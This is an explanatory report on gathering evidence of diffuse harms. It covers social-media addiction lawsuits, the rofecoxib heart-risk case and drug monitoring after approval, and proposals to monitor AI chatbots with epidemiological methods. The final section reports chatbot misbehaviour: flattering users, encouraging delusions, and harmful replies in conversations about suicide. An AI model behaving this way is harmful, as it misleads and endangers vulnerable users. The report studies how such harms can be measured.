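Juries began to consider such evidence in early 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and Meta appealed in July.

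New Mexico won a separate case. CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* reports that the jury found Meta had harmed young users' mental health knowingly and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The jurors imposed $375 million in penalties. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for the treatment of young people, and Meta said it would appeal. (A $25 billion penalty in New Mexico in October concerned privacy and hate speech instead.)

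Most of the other leading cases ended without a verdict. Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok all settled with a Kentucky school district before its trial in June. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta and then Snap settled with two teenagers. Thousands of lawsuits are still pending.

The largest settlement came on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland and a day after the head of Instagram testified. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay nearly every state a combined total of up to $18 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. About $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms. Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and will stop showing them like counts. The deal needed court approval.

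These outcomes do not settle the scientific argument. A jury in a negligence case decides whether a company's conduct harmed one particular person, which it may have done even if the average user is unaffected. A company may settle because a trial is risky or embarrassing. But the lawsuits did give outsiders access to evidence. According to EPIC, a privacy campaign group, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, which they obtained through the courts. This is a slow way to get data, since the first verdict came 22 years after Facebook's launch.

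### Surveys, staggered launches and access

The college study was possible only because the National College Health Assessment had started asking students about their mental health four years before Facebook existed. A survey that began in 2006 would have found hardly any colleges without Facebook to compare with the rest. But the assessment never asked whether students used social media, so the economists could not separate users from their classmates. Its organisers also revised the questions so heavily after spring 2008 that later answers are hard to compare with earlier ones. A survey meant to detect the effects of AI would need a few questions about AI use, and its core questions on mood, friendships and skills would have to stay the same for years.

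A staggered launch delays a company somewhat, but Facebook accepted that delay for commercial reasons and still grew extremely fast. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to most of the world on a single day in November 2022. No group of American colleges got access a year later than the others, so nobody can repeat the Facebook comparison for ChatGPT.

Outside researchers also needed Meta's help for the 2020 experiment. Meta placed the invitations at the top of users' feeds, switched off the accounts and supplied records of use. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. These were good terms, but Meta could have declined to take part. The paper on emotional state did not appear until April 2025, more than four years after the experiment ended.

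The August settlement creates a more permanent arrangement. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, and will publish summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor's job is to check Meta's compliance rather than teenagers' well-being. Scientific American reports that the settlement also sets up a research foundation to study well-being.

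The new limits could become a natural experiment. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement, so if Meta leaves its apps unchanged there, researchers could compare teenagers in those states with teenagers elsewhere. Two states would make a weak comparison group, and New Mexico's court has ordered changes of its own. The comparison would also need surveys from before the limits took effect. Introducing the limits state by state in a random order would have allowed a much better comparison.

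## Rofecoxib and the monitoring of medicines after approval

No authority had the job of watching for harm while Facebook spread through American colleges. Medicines have had such authorities for decades, and the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects goes back to 1968. Yet the American company Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, for more than five years before withdrawing it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026).

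### Fewer stomach bleeds, more heart attacks

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach lining's protection, which can lead to ulcers and bleeding. By one estimate from the time, these complications put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital every year and killed 16,500. Rofecoxib selectively blocks COX-2, so Merck expected it to relieve pain as well as the older drugs did while causing fewer bleeds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999.

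Merck tested this expectation in a trial called VIGOR, which Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published in November 2000 as *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. The researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The drugs worked equally well against arthritis. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years (100 people treated for one year), compared with 4.5 on naproxen. Treating about 41 patients with rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would therefore prevent one such event.

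The researchers had also foreseen a possible difference in heart attacks. COX-1 helps blood to clot, so naproxen, which blocks it, might prevent some clots that rofecoxib would not. Independent committees checked every suspected cardiovascular event, but only for a later analysis that would combine several trials. The plan for VIGOR included no separate analysis of these events.

The paper reported heart attacks in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group, and described this as a lower rate with naproxen. The journal's editors later learned that these figures left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). At least two of the paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. The full count was 20 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, a relative risk of 5 (95%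 confidence interval 1.7 to 20).

In the same trial, patients on rofecoxib had 21 fewer perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds (16 against 37), so the 16 extra heart attacks offset much of the benefit in the most serious outcomes. But patients in VIGOR took twice the maximum dose approved for long-term use, and death rates in the two groups were similar.

### Was naproxen protecting the heart?

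VIGOR had no placebo group, and an editorial by Drazen (2005) gives three possible explanations for its results. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, naproxen might prevent them, or the difference between the two drugs might be due to chance. Merck's researchers favoured the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Karha and Topol objected in 2004 that nobody had ever proved or measured such an effect.

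*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) examined the health records of 1.4 million Californians who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high for rofecoxib users (interval 1.10 to 2.32) as for people taking celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor. At high doses of rofecoxib, the ratio was 3.58. Naproxen users had slightly higher odds than people who had stopped taking such painkillers (1.14, interval 1.00 to 1.30), so there was no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

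By then Merck had withdrawn the drug. The FDA had received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label carried no warning about them until April 2002. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to request further safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) report that an internal Merck analysis in April 2001 found about three times as many deaths with rofecoxib as with placebo in two Alzheimer's trials, and that Merck did not give it to the FDA promptly. By June 2001, pooling all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials would have shown 35% more deaths and cardiovascular events with rofecoxib, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

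Merck and the FDA had a figure for heart attacks four years before the withdrawal, so this case differs from one in which nobody has measured the harm when a company makes its decision. But VIGOR was designed to test the drug's effect on gut events, and the heart attacks were an unplanned finding for which a reassuring explanation was available.

### A placebo group in a bowel trial

The evidence that ended the argument came from the APPROVe trial, which Merck hoped would show that rofecoxib prevents adenomas, the growths that doctors look for in a colonoscopy. In the trial, 2,586 people who had already had an adenoma took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo every day for up to three years.

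*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The explanation that naproxen protected the heart did not apply, because this trial compared rofecoxib with placebo. The researchers stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide.

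A trial needs about 3,500 patient-years in each group to detect a rise in risk from 0.78% to 1.50% a year, by Lehr's formula. APPROVe had just over 3,000, so it could have missed even a near-doubling of the risk.

### Did the risk take 18 months to appear?

Bresalier and colleagues reported similar rates in the two groups for the first 18 months and a difference only after that. They had not planned this comparison. Merck and its lawyers nevertheless embraced the 18-month threshold, which implied that the drug had not harmed people who took it for a shorter time, according to Patient Care Online's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late*.

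The journal corrected the analysis in 2006. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* quotes the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who argued that the rofecoxib and placebo groups began to diverge within four to six months. The statistician Stephen Lagakos warned that dropouts might have biased the result. In the rofecoxib group, 32% had stopped treatment early, compared with 25% on placebo, and high blood pressure was a common reason. The original analysis excluded anything that happened more than 14 days after the last dose, so if a patient stopped because of high blood pressure and had a heart attack a month later, the heart attack was not counted.

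Small numbers may also explain the apparent delay. Graham and colleagues pointed out that the trial had little power to detect a difference in the first 18 months. In their own data, people who developed serious heart disease on rofecoxib had been taking it for less than four months on average.

*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib (2008)* reports the final analysis, for which researchers tried to follow everyone for at least a year after treatment and succeeded with 84%. In the rofecoxib group, 59 people had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke or died of a cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown cause, compared with 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79 (1.17 to 2.73). The ratio did not change substantially over time, which is compatible with a risk that rises early and lasts for a year after people stop taking the drug.

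The harm showed up in VIGOR within nine months, so the delay seems to have been more in recognising it than in its development. This makes rofecoxib a better example of a widely spread harm than of a delayed one.

### The estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases

Graham and colleagues estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. They combined sales figures with relative risks from the two trials. The calculation is

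extra cases = T · r · [h·(R₁ − 1) + (1 − h)·(R₂ − 1)]

The estimate of extra heart attacks caused by rofecoxib used a relative risk of 5 at a high dose, from the VIGOR trial, and 2 at a standard dose, from the APPROVe trial. High doses made up 17.6% of prescriptions, and the usual rate of heart attacks was taken as 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 people per year. The resulting range implies that people spent a total of about 7.3 million person-years on the drug, or 25 days for each of 106.7 million prescriptions.

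The result depends heavily on the relative risks, and the value of 5 is based on only 24 heart attacks. When rofecoxib users were compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers, the odds ratios in the Californian data were lower, at 3.00 for high doses and 1.23 for standard doses. With those values, the same formula gives about 31,000 to 49,000 cases, which is still a very large number for a harm that few doctors could have noticed.

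Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. The figure comes from applying the excess found in the APPROVe trial, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million users. Patients in the trial took rofecoxib for 2.4 years on average, and many ordinary users took it for much less time, so the true figure is probably far lower.

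### Why doctors' reports missed the heart attacks

Monitoring after approval has long relied on spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients or companies tell an authority about a suspected side effect. These reports miss harms that nobody suspects the drug of causing.

Suppose a million people take a new painkiller for a year. Without it, 8,000 of them would have had a heart attack, and the drug raises that risk by half, causing 4,000 more. A doctor with 100 of these patients would expect 1.2 heart attacks in the year instead of 0.8, a difference too small to notice. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, add that rheumatic disease itself raises the risk of a heart attack, so doctors had another explanation for the heart attacks they saw.

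Suppose the same drug also causes a severe skin reaction in 40 people, when only two in a million would normally get it. Each of the 40 doctors sees something very unusual in a patient who has just started a new medicine, and many will report it. The drug causes about 100 times as many heart attacks as skin reactions, but the reports reveal only the skin reactions.

Analysts search report databases for reactions that are unusually common among the reports on one drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

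PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

The letters refer to the cells of a two-by-two table. These figures are invented:

| Reports about | Severe skin reaction | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The new painkiller | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | c = 200 | d = 99,800 | 100,000 |

The skin reaction makes up 2% of reports on the painkiller and 0.2% of reports on other medicines, so the ratio is 10. A common rule is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test suggests the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If heart attacks made up 3% of reports both on the painkiller and on other medicines, their ratio would be 1, which would not prompt an investigation under this rule.

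The database does not record how many people took the drug, so the ratio compares reports with other reports and can't show how often a reaction happens. Many reports of one side effect can also hide another. If patients sent 2,000 more reports of nausea from the painkiller, the skin reaction's share would fall from 2% to 0.7% and its ratio from 10 to 3.3.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. If doctors failed to report the same proportion of every reaction to every drug, the ratio would not be biased, although having fewer reports would make it less certain. The ratio becomes misleading when people report one combination of drug and reaction more readily than others. If newspapers linked the painkiller to heart attacks and reports of them rose from 30 to 300, the ratio would jump from 1 to almost 8, even though the drug was no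 more dangerous than before.

Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database using a measure similar to the proportional reporting ratio but more cautious, because it gives little weight to small numbers of reports. They found no report of an acute heart attack on rofecoxib before the last quarter of 2003. The measure passed its warning threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, just after rofecoxib's withdrawal, and later peaked above 48. About 93% of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only afterwards. The researchers suspect that publicity and perhaps lawsuits prompted the reports. Their narrow search terms left out the plain term "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed some early reports.

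In March 2026 the FDA made its reports easier to search by replacing seven databases with one, which publishes reports immediately instead of every quarter, according to PharmTech (2026). This should help with reactions that doctors recognise, but not with those they never suspect a medicine of causing.

### Searching health records

In active surveillance, an authority searches for harm instead of waiting for reports. It uses records that hospitals, doctors and insurers already keep, which show who received a drug and who later had a heart attack, whether or not anyone connected the two.

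Patadia and colleagues tested in hindsight whether health databases covering 30 million people in four European countries could have revealed the risk earlier. By the third quarter of 2000, four years before reports of suspected side effects raised an alarm, the databases showed that heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as at other times (confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72). In practice, the data would have arrived six months to a year late. The method also did not correct for confounding, and the ratio fell to about 2 over the following years, perhaps because the first people to get the drug were in worse health than those who got it later.

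The United States built a permanent system for monitoring approved medicines after a 2007 law required one. The FDA's Sentinel System began full-scale operation in 2016, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*, and by October 2025 it was gathering new data on about 139 million people. Insurers and health systems hold the records and convert them to a common format. The FDA can then run the same analysis program on each set and combine the results without building a central patient file.

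The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how a published case raised suspicion about nadolol, a beta-blocker, after an infant's blood sugar fell dangerously during treatment. The FDA used Sentinel's records to find out how many children took such drugs and how often this happened, which individual reports cannot show. It then approved new warnings.

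Sentinel can also show that a precaution is unnecessary. The FDA used Sentinel data when it ended special restrictions on clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, and alosetron, a bowel drug. After a study of serious infections in people taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, it decided no action was needed. The FDA has also searched for problems it had no prior reason to suspect. By the end of 2024, these searches had produced two statistical alerts, neither of which warranted a full evaluation.

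Sentinel's main weakness is its reliance on insurance claims, which can show that a doctor billed for treating a heart attack but often lack details such as test results. Between 2016 and 2024, the FDA judged the system's standard tools insufficient for 333 of 579 safety concerns. The agency has since added health records with more clinical detail to fill some of the gaps.

### Patients as their own comparison

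Comparisons between people who take a drug and people who don't can be confounded. The self-controlled case series avoids much of this problem by comparing each patient's time on the drug with the same patient's time off it. Researchers using this method study only people who had the event and check whether it happened more often while they were taking the drug.

If a patient spends time e on the drug and time u off it, and the drug multiplies the risk by ρ, the probability that a single event falls in the time on the drug is

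ρe / (ρe + u)

Suppose a study includes 300 people who each had one heart attack during four years of observation and took the drug for one of those years. If the drug had no effect, about 75 of the heart attacks would occur in the year of treatment. If 120 occur in that year and 180 in the other three, the rate is 120 a year with the drug and 60 a year without it. The estimate of ρ, the ratio of these rates, is then 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.5.

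Sex, genes and anything else that stays the same in both periods cancel out. Researchers must still adjust for age, and other changes can bias the result. A flare-up of arthritis, for example, could both lead someone to take a painkiller and strain the heart. The method also assumes that the event does not affect later treatment, but a doctor may well avoid prescribing the drug after a heart attack. It suits sudden events and temporary effects. If the risk stays high for a year after treatment, as the final APPROVe analysis suggests, some of the harm falls in the comparison period and the estimate is too low.

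Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the closely related case-crossover design, which uses only data from before the event and so avoids the problem of treatment changing after it. They studied British patients who had used rofecoxib and had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Patients had a recent prescription in 42% of the three-month periods just before the event and in 29% of earlier periods, a risk ratio of 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18). The design would have revealed the harm two years after launch. A conventional comparison with other patients took three years and found an increase in risk of only 18% over the whole period.

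The early warning is less reliable than it looks, because people are more likely to be taking an increasingly popular new drug this month than a year ago, whether or not it harms them. This inflates the ratio most in the first years, so it may have inflated the two-year estimate of 3.94. A Danish study cited by Moslemzadeh and colleagues corrected for such trends by comparing patients with people who had not had a heart attack, and it detected the harm after a year and a half.

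Both teams knew which drug and which harm to look for. Researchers could have learned this from the VIGOR results in 2000. They could then have used records to test the claim about naproxen within a year or two, since the records include people who took neither drug.

### Studies required after approval

The 2007 law also gave the FDA more power to require companies to study a medicine after approval. Sentinel Operations Center explains that the agency can require an observational study only if reports and Sentinel's standard tools would not answer the question, and a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough.

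Companies often complete post-approval studies late, and some never start them. Recruiting is harder once any doctor can prescribe the drug, because patients have little reason to accept a 50% chance of a placebo. The company already has its approval and may have more to lose than to gain from the result. Some delays are outside the company's control because researchers cannot study a rare side effect until enough people have taken the drug. The FDA has the same problem with its own Sentinel studies. It had planned these studies for 12 drugs at approval, but for seven of them it was still monitoring whether enough people were using the drug.

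It is hard to tell whether the law has made the system faster. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions (2026)* found no overall difference in the time to a medicine's first safety action, such as a new warning, before and after the law. Among medicines that had such an action within five years of approval, the median time was shorter after the law. The first action also came much sooner for medicines with a required study. But the FDA is likely to require studies of the drugs that worry it most, so the requirement itself may not be why action came sooner.

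### What monitoring depends on

These methods need conditions that medicine usually meets, but anyone who wants to use them for AI would have to check those conditions. The most basic is a record of who took which drug and when. Pharmacies and insurers keep one because they dispense the drug or pay for it. The methods are weaker when the record is incomplete. Moslemzadeh and colleagues, for example, could not see which patients had bought aspirin or other painkillers without a prescription.

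A system like Sentinel can also only search for outcomes that someone else has already recorded. Hospitals record heart attacks to treat patients and get paid, even if nobody suspects a drug. No comparable record exists when someone becomes a little lonelier or less skilled, so the system would have nothing to search.

Monitoring after approval requires a product to stay the same long enough for evidence to accumulate. A 25 mg tablet of rofecoxib in 2004 contained the same drug as one in 2000, so researchers could combine evidence from different years. They could not have done this if Merck had changed the molecule every few months.

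Finally, an authority must be able and willing to act on what it learns. After VIGOR, the FDA took almost two years to change the label, when it still had to negotiate such changes with the company. Merck later withdrew rofecoxib voluntarily. Acting too quickly can also harm patients, since a false alarm can deprive them of a useful drug.

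## Applying drug-safety and epidemiological methods to AI

Chatbots meet few of the conditions that drug monitoring depends on, since there are no pharmacy records of who uses them and developers change the models every few months. In 2025 and 2026 researchers still proposed several ways to adapt drug monitoring and epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, to AI. They have tried some of these on real data, with mixed results, but have not tried the others.

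### Counting incidents

The best-known collection of AI incidents, the crowdsourced AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news stories and held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its counts depend on how often AI causes harm, how widely it is used and how much the press covers incidents, and they don't separate these factors.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for one kind of harm. They estimated the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged an American user or failed to discourage them. They began with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users, then multiplied the result by the proportion of undesirable replies in OpenAI's own tests.

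| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching entries in the database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total harm grew. The database alone shows a sixfold increase. The estimates are rough. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true number of harmful replies is probably lower, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. After allowing for guessed margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% chance that the rate of harm fell while use rose.

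Six of the 12 entries for 2025 concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Such databases over-represent dramatic events because a death can lead to a lawsuit and then a news story, while a bad reply that the user ignores leaves no public trace. For harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

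Statistical corrections may not make the incident counts reliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted methods for tracking epidemics. It sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare incidents under control. Self-driving cars were a good test because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year.

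The researchers classified each month twice, once from the incident database and once from the state's records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would happen by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each source produces each phase. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With pₑ at 9.7%, kappa was 0.062.

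This test was somewhat harsh. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, whereas the state recorded at least one collision in every month, so the two could not have agreed more than 46% of the time. But even in the months when the database had an incident, the phases matched only a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance. The two sources also record different events, since newspapers seldom report minor collisions.

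Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by reading the reports. From the database, they picked out Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. However, they read the reports themselves and already knew the industry's history, so an independent panel still needs to test the method. The events they found also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

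In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system closer to the ones for drugs and aircraft, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from everyone else. They advise limiting compulsory reporting at first to a few narrowly defined, severe events, because broad criteria could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. This makes sense for rare disasters, but it would exclude most of the harms that are hardest to see. For example, if millions of users became slightly lonelier, none of them would be severely harmed, and there would be no specific event to report.

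### Pooling reports from users

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. They based this partly on the American reporting system for vaccines. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in some people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine, researchers analysed the pooled reports and found that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single report could have shown.

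The administrator of a reporting system could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a charity or regulator. A developer can check its own records and fix a fault quickly, but it can ignore the reports. An outside body can put pressure on the developer, but it knows little about how people use the product beyond what they report.

Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI by June 2026. In one smaller trial, a hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments. Clinicians differed in how they gave feedback, and the analysis did not yet correct for this. In an earlier one, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to gather reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak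 English.

Social media already serves as an informal reporting system, but Dai and colleagues point out that it favours problems that spread easily online, as ChatGPT's flattery did in April 2025. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed delusions over weeks of talking to ChatGPT. National magazines covered those posts, but OpenAI did not respond to them as strongly as it did to the flattery.

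In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, tried to use such posts more systematically. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and ran them through a language model, which selected 575,000 as being about harm from AI. In a check of 100 posts, the model missed very few relevant ones, but about 30% of those it selected were not really about harm.

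About 8,500 posts expressed grief at losing an AI companion. They peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. The method was fast, since both peaks appeared within days. Many existing lists of AI risks have no category for this kind of grief, so Rowe and colleagues found something that experts had largely overlooked.

But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and few dealt with harms to society as a whole. The posts also can't be used to estimate how many people use AI without complaint, so an increase in posts may only reflect wider use.

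User reports also miss harms that people don't connect with the product, as happened with rofecoxib's heart attacks. Someone will notice if their AI companion disappears, but may not notice that they have called friends a little less often since getting a chatbot, and can't tell whether the chatbot was the reason. To find that kind of harm, researchers have to measure outcomes in users whether or not they complain, and compare those users with people who have had less exposure.

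### What counts as exposure to AI

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between ambient pollution, which is in the shared air, and personal exposure, which is what each person breathes in. In their framework, personal exposure to AI means choosing to use it, for example by asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure comes from AI that other people and institutions use. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an insurance claim assessed by an algorithm, or wait longer in an emergency department because software ranked another patient first.

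People who don't use AI are still exposed to it through their surroundings, so a study that compares users with non-users has no unexposed group. Researchers can study personal exposure by following individuals, but to study ambient exposure they have to compare whole populations, such as countries with different rules.

Parikh and colleagues describe personal exposure along five dimensions: access, choice of tools, intensity, purpose and dependence. A single figure such as hours per day measures only part of one dimension. Parikh and colleagues also include institutional features, such as the law, a platform's safety filters and how often the platform updates its model.

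Much of what is known about AI use comes from companies' logs, which cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. A company can compare heavy users with light ones, but its logs have no data on people who never signed up, or on users after they leave.

Adding non-users would not be enough, because they differ from users in other ways. In a survey of 1,163 American adults, 73% of those without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Education also affects health, so a simple comparison could make AI use look healthier than it is. When Parikh and colleagues published the framework in April 2026, no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes. The framework is still a proposal, illustrated with survey data on who uses AI and for what.

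### Chatbots and new depression in teenagers

Parikh and colleagues recommend target trial emulation, among other methods. Researchers first write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it using data on people who made their own choices. They must therefore decide in advance who belongs in the study, what they are comparing and when follow-up starts.

Parikh and colleagues also sketch a study of chatbot use and new depression among adolescents, which works well as a target trial. They leave some parts open, so the two levels of use, the screening test at the start and the follow-up in the plan below are illustrative additions.

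| Part of the trial | Plan |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 13 to 17, no previous diagnosis of depression, and a score below 11 on a depression questionnaire at the start |
| Exposure | At least an hour a day with chatbots for 12 months, compared with less than ten minutes a day, measured by self-report and app records |
| Outcome | A score of 11 or more on the same questionnaire, or a diagnosis of depression |
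| Confounders | Mental health at the start, family income and education, social media use and friendships |
| Follow-up | A survey every three months for two years, starting when the teenager enters the study |

The screening test matters because many depressed teenagers have no diagnosis, and researchers could otherwise mistake existing depression for new cases. The starting point matters too. Suppose a girl becomes depressed in March and starts talking to a chatbot for hours a day in April. If researchers classified her by her average use over the whole year, they would count her as a heavy user who became depressed, although the depression came first.

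In a real trial, chance would decide who used the chatbot, but here researchers have to correct for teenagers' reasons for using it. One way is to give more weight to people whose level of use was unusual for someone like them. In an invented group of 5,000 teenagers, suppose chatbots have no effect on depression. Of the 1,000 who are lonely at the start, 60% become heavy users and 10% become depressed. Of the other 4,000, 20% become heavy users and 4% become depressed.

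| | Heavy users | New depression | Light users | New depression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lonely at the start | 600 | 60 | 400 | 40 |
| Not lonely | 800 | 32 | 3,200 | 128 |
| Total | 1,400 | 92 (6.6%) | 3,600 | 168 (4.7%) |
| Total after weighting | 5,000 | 260 (5.2%) | 5,000 | 260 (5.2%) |

Before weighting, heavy users appear to have a 41% higher risk, even though the chatbot has no effect on risk. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone equally lonely would have the same level of use. Lonely teenagers had a 40% chance of being light users and a 60% chance of being heavy users, so each lonely light user counts as 2.5 people and each lonely heavy user as 1.67. After weighting, both groups represent the same mixture of lonely and other teenagers, and the false difference in risk disappears.

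Researchers can recalculate the weights at every survey. This helps because loneliness may both result from earlier chatbot use and cause later use, so an ordinary adjustment for it would remove part of the effect they are looking for.

Weighting cannot correct for anything researchers did not record, such as a break-up between two surveys. The study would also have to be large. If 5% of light users developed depression in a year and heavy use raised this to 6%, the study would need about 8,300 teenagers in each group by Lehr's formula, and more if the weights were uneven.

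### Measuring people over months

Mitchell and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, want developers to measure changes in users as well as in models' replies. Psychologists already have validated scales for loneliness, mental effort, well-being and, more recently, compulsive chatbot use. These scales are fixed questionnaires that researchers have tested on large groups to check what they measure.

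Scales have their own weaknesses. People can misjudge their own behaviour. For example, the participants who gave up AI for two weeks may have misjudged how much they used it when they later reported their use. Many scales also reflect Western ideas of health and may work less well elsewhere. Some researchers are trying to replace these questionnaires with software that estimates a person's state from their messages, but the software could miss sadness that a person never mentions to a chatbot.

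Tests that look at one conversation at a time can also miss patterns that emerge over several. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who hints at depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation, this might be curiosity, but spread over ten weekly conversations, it could be a sign of serious trouble.

They compare three ways to collect data over time:

| Method | Advantage | Main weaknesses | Use so far |
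|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Can show that a particular behaviour, such as flattery, causes a change | People drop out or behave differently when watched, and most trials last only weeks | Several trials of three to twelve weeks |
| Field studies | Show what people do in ordinary life | Other events may explain the changes, and companies hold most of the data | Studies of usage logs, public conversations and chats that users donate |
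| Simulated users | Can test dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk | Long simulations become unrealistic, repeat stereotypes and cannot reveal risks missing from the training data | Mostly simulations of a few sessions |

Researchers can use a simulated user, a language model playing a person, to show that a chatbot encourages a delusion, but not to measure how often real people come to believe one. Field studies could help researchers choose which behaviours to test in trials, and simulations could help them remove the most dangerous versions before anyone takes part. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to train models on long-term outcomes instead of immediate approval, but that requires measurements that hardly exist yet.

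An average can hide harm to one group. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposed that independent bodies monitor AI products continuously, with a separate baseline for each of six age groups. Longer sessions might reflect healthy interest among adults but unhealthy attachment among teenagers. If teenagers made up 5% of users and their sessions became 40% longer, the overall average would rise by only 2%, which could easily go unnoticed.

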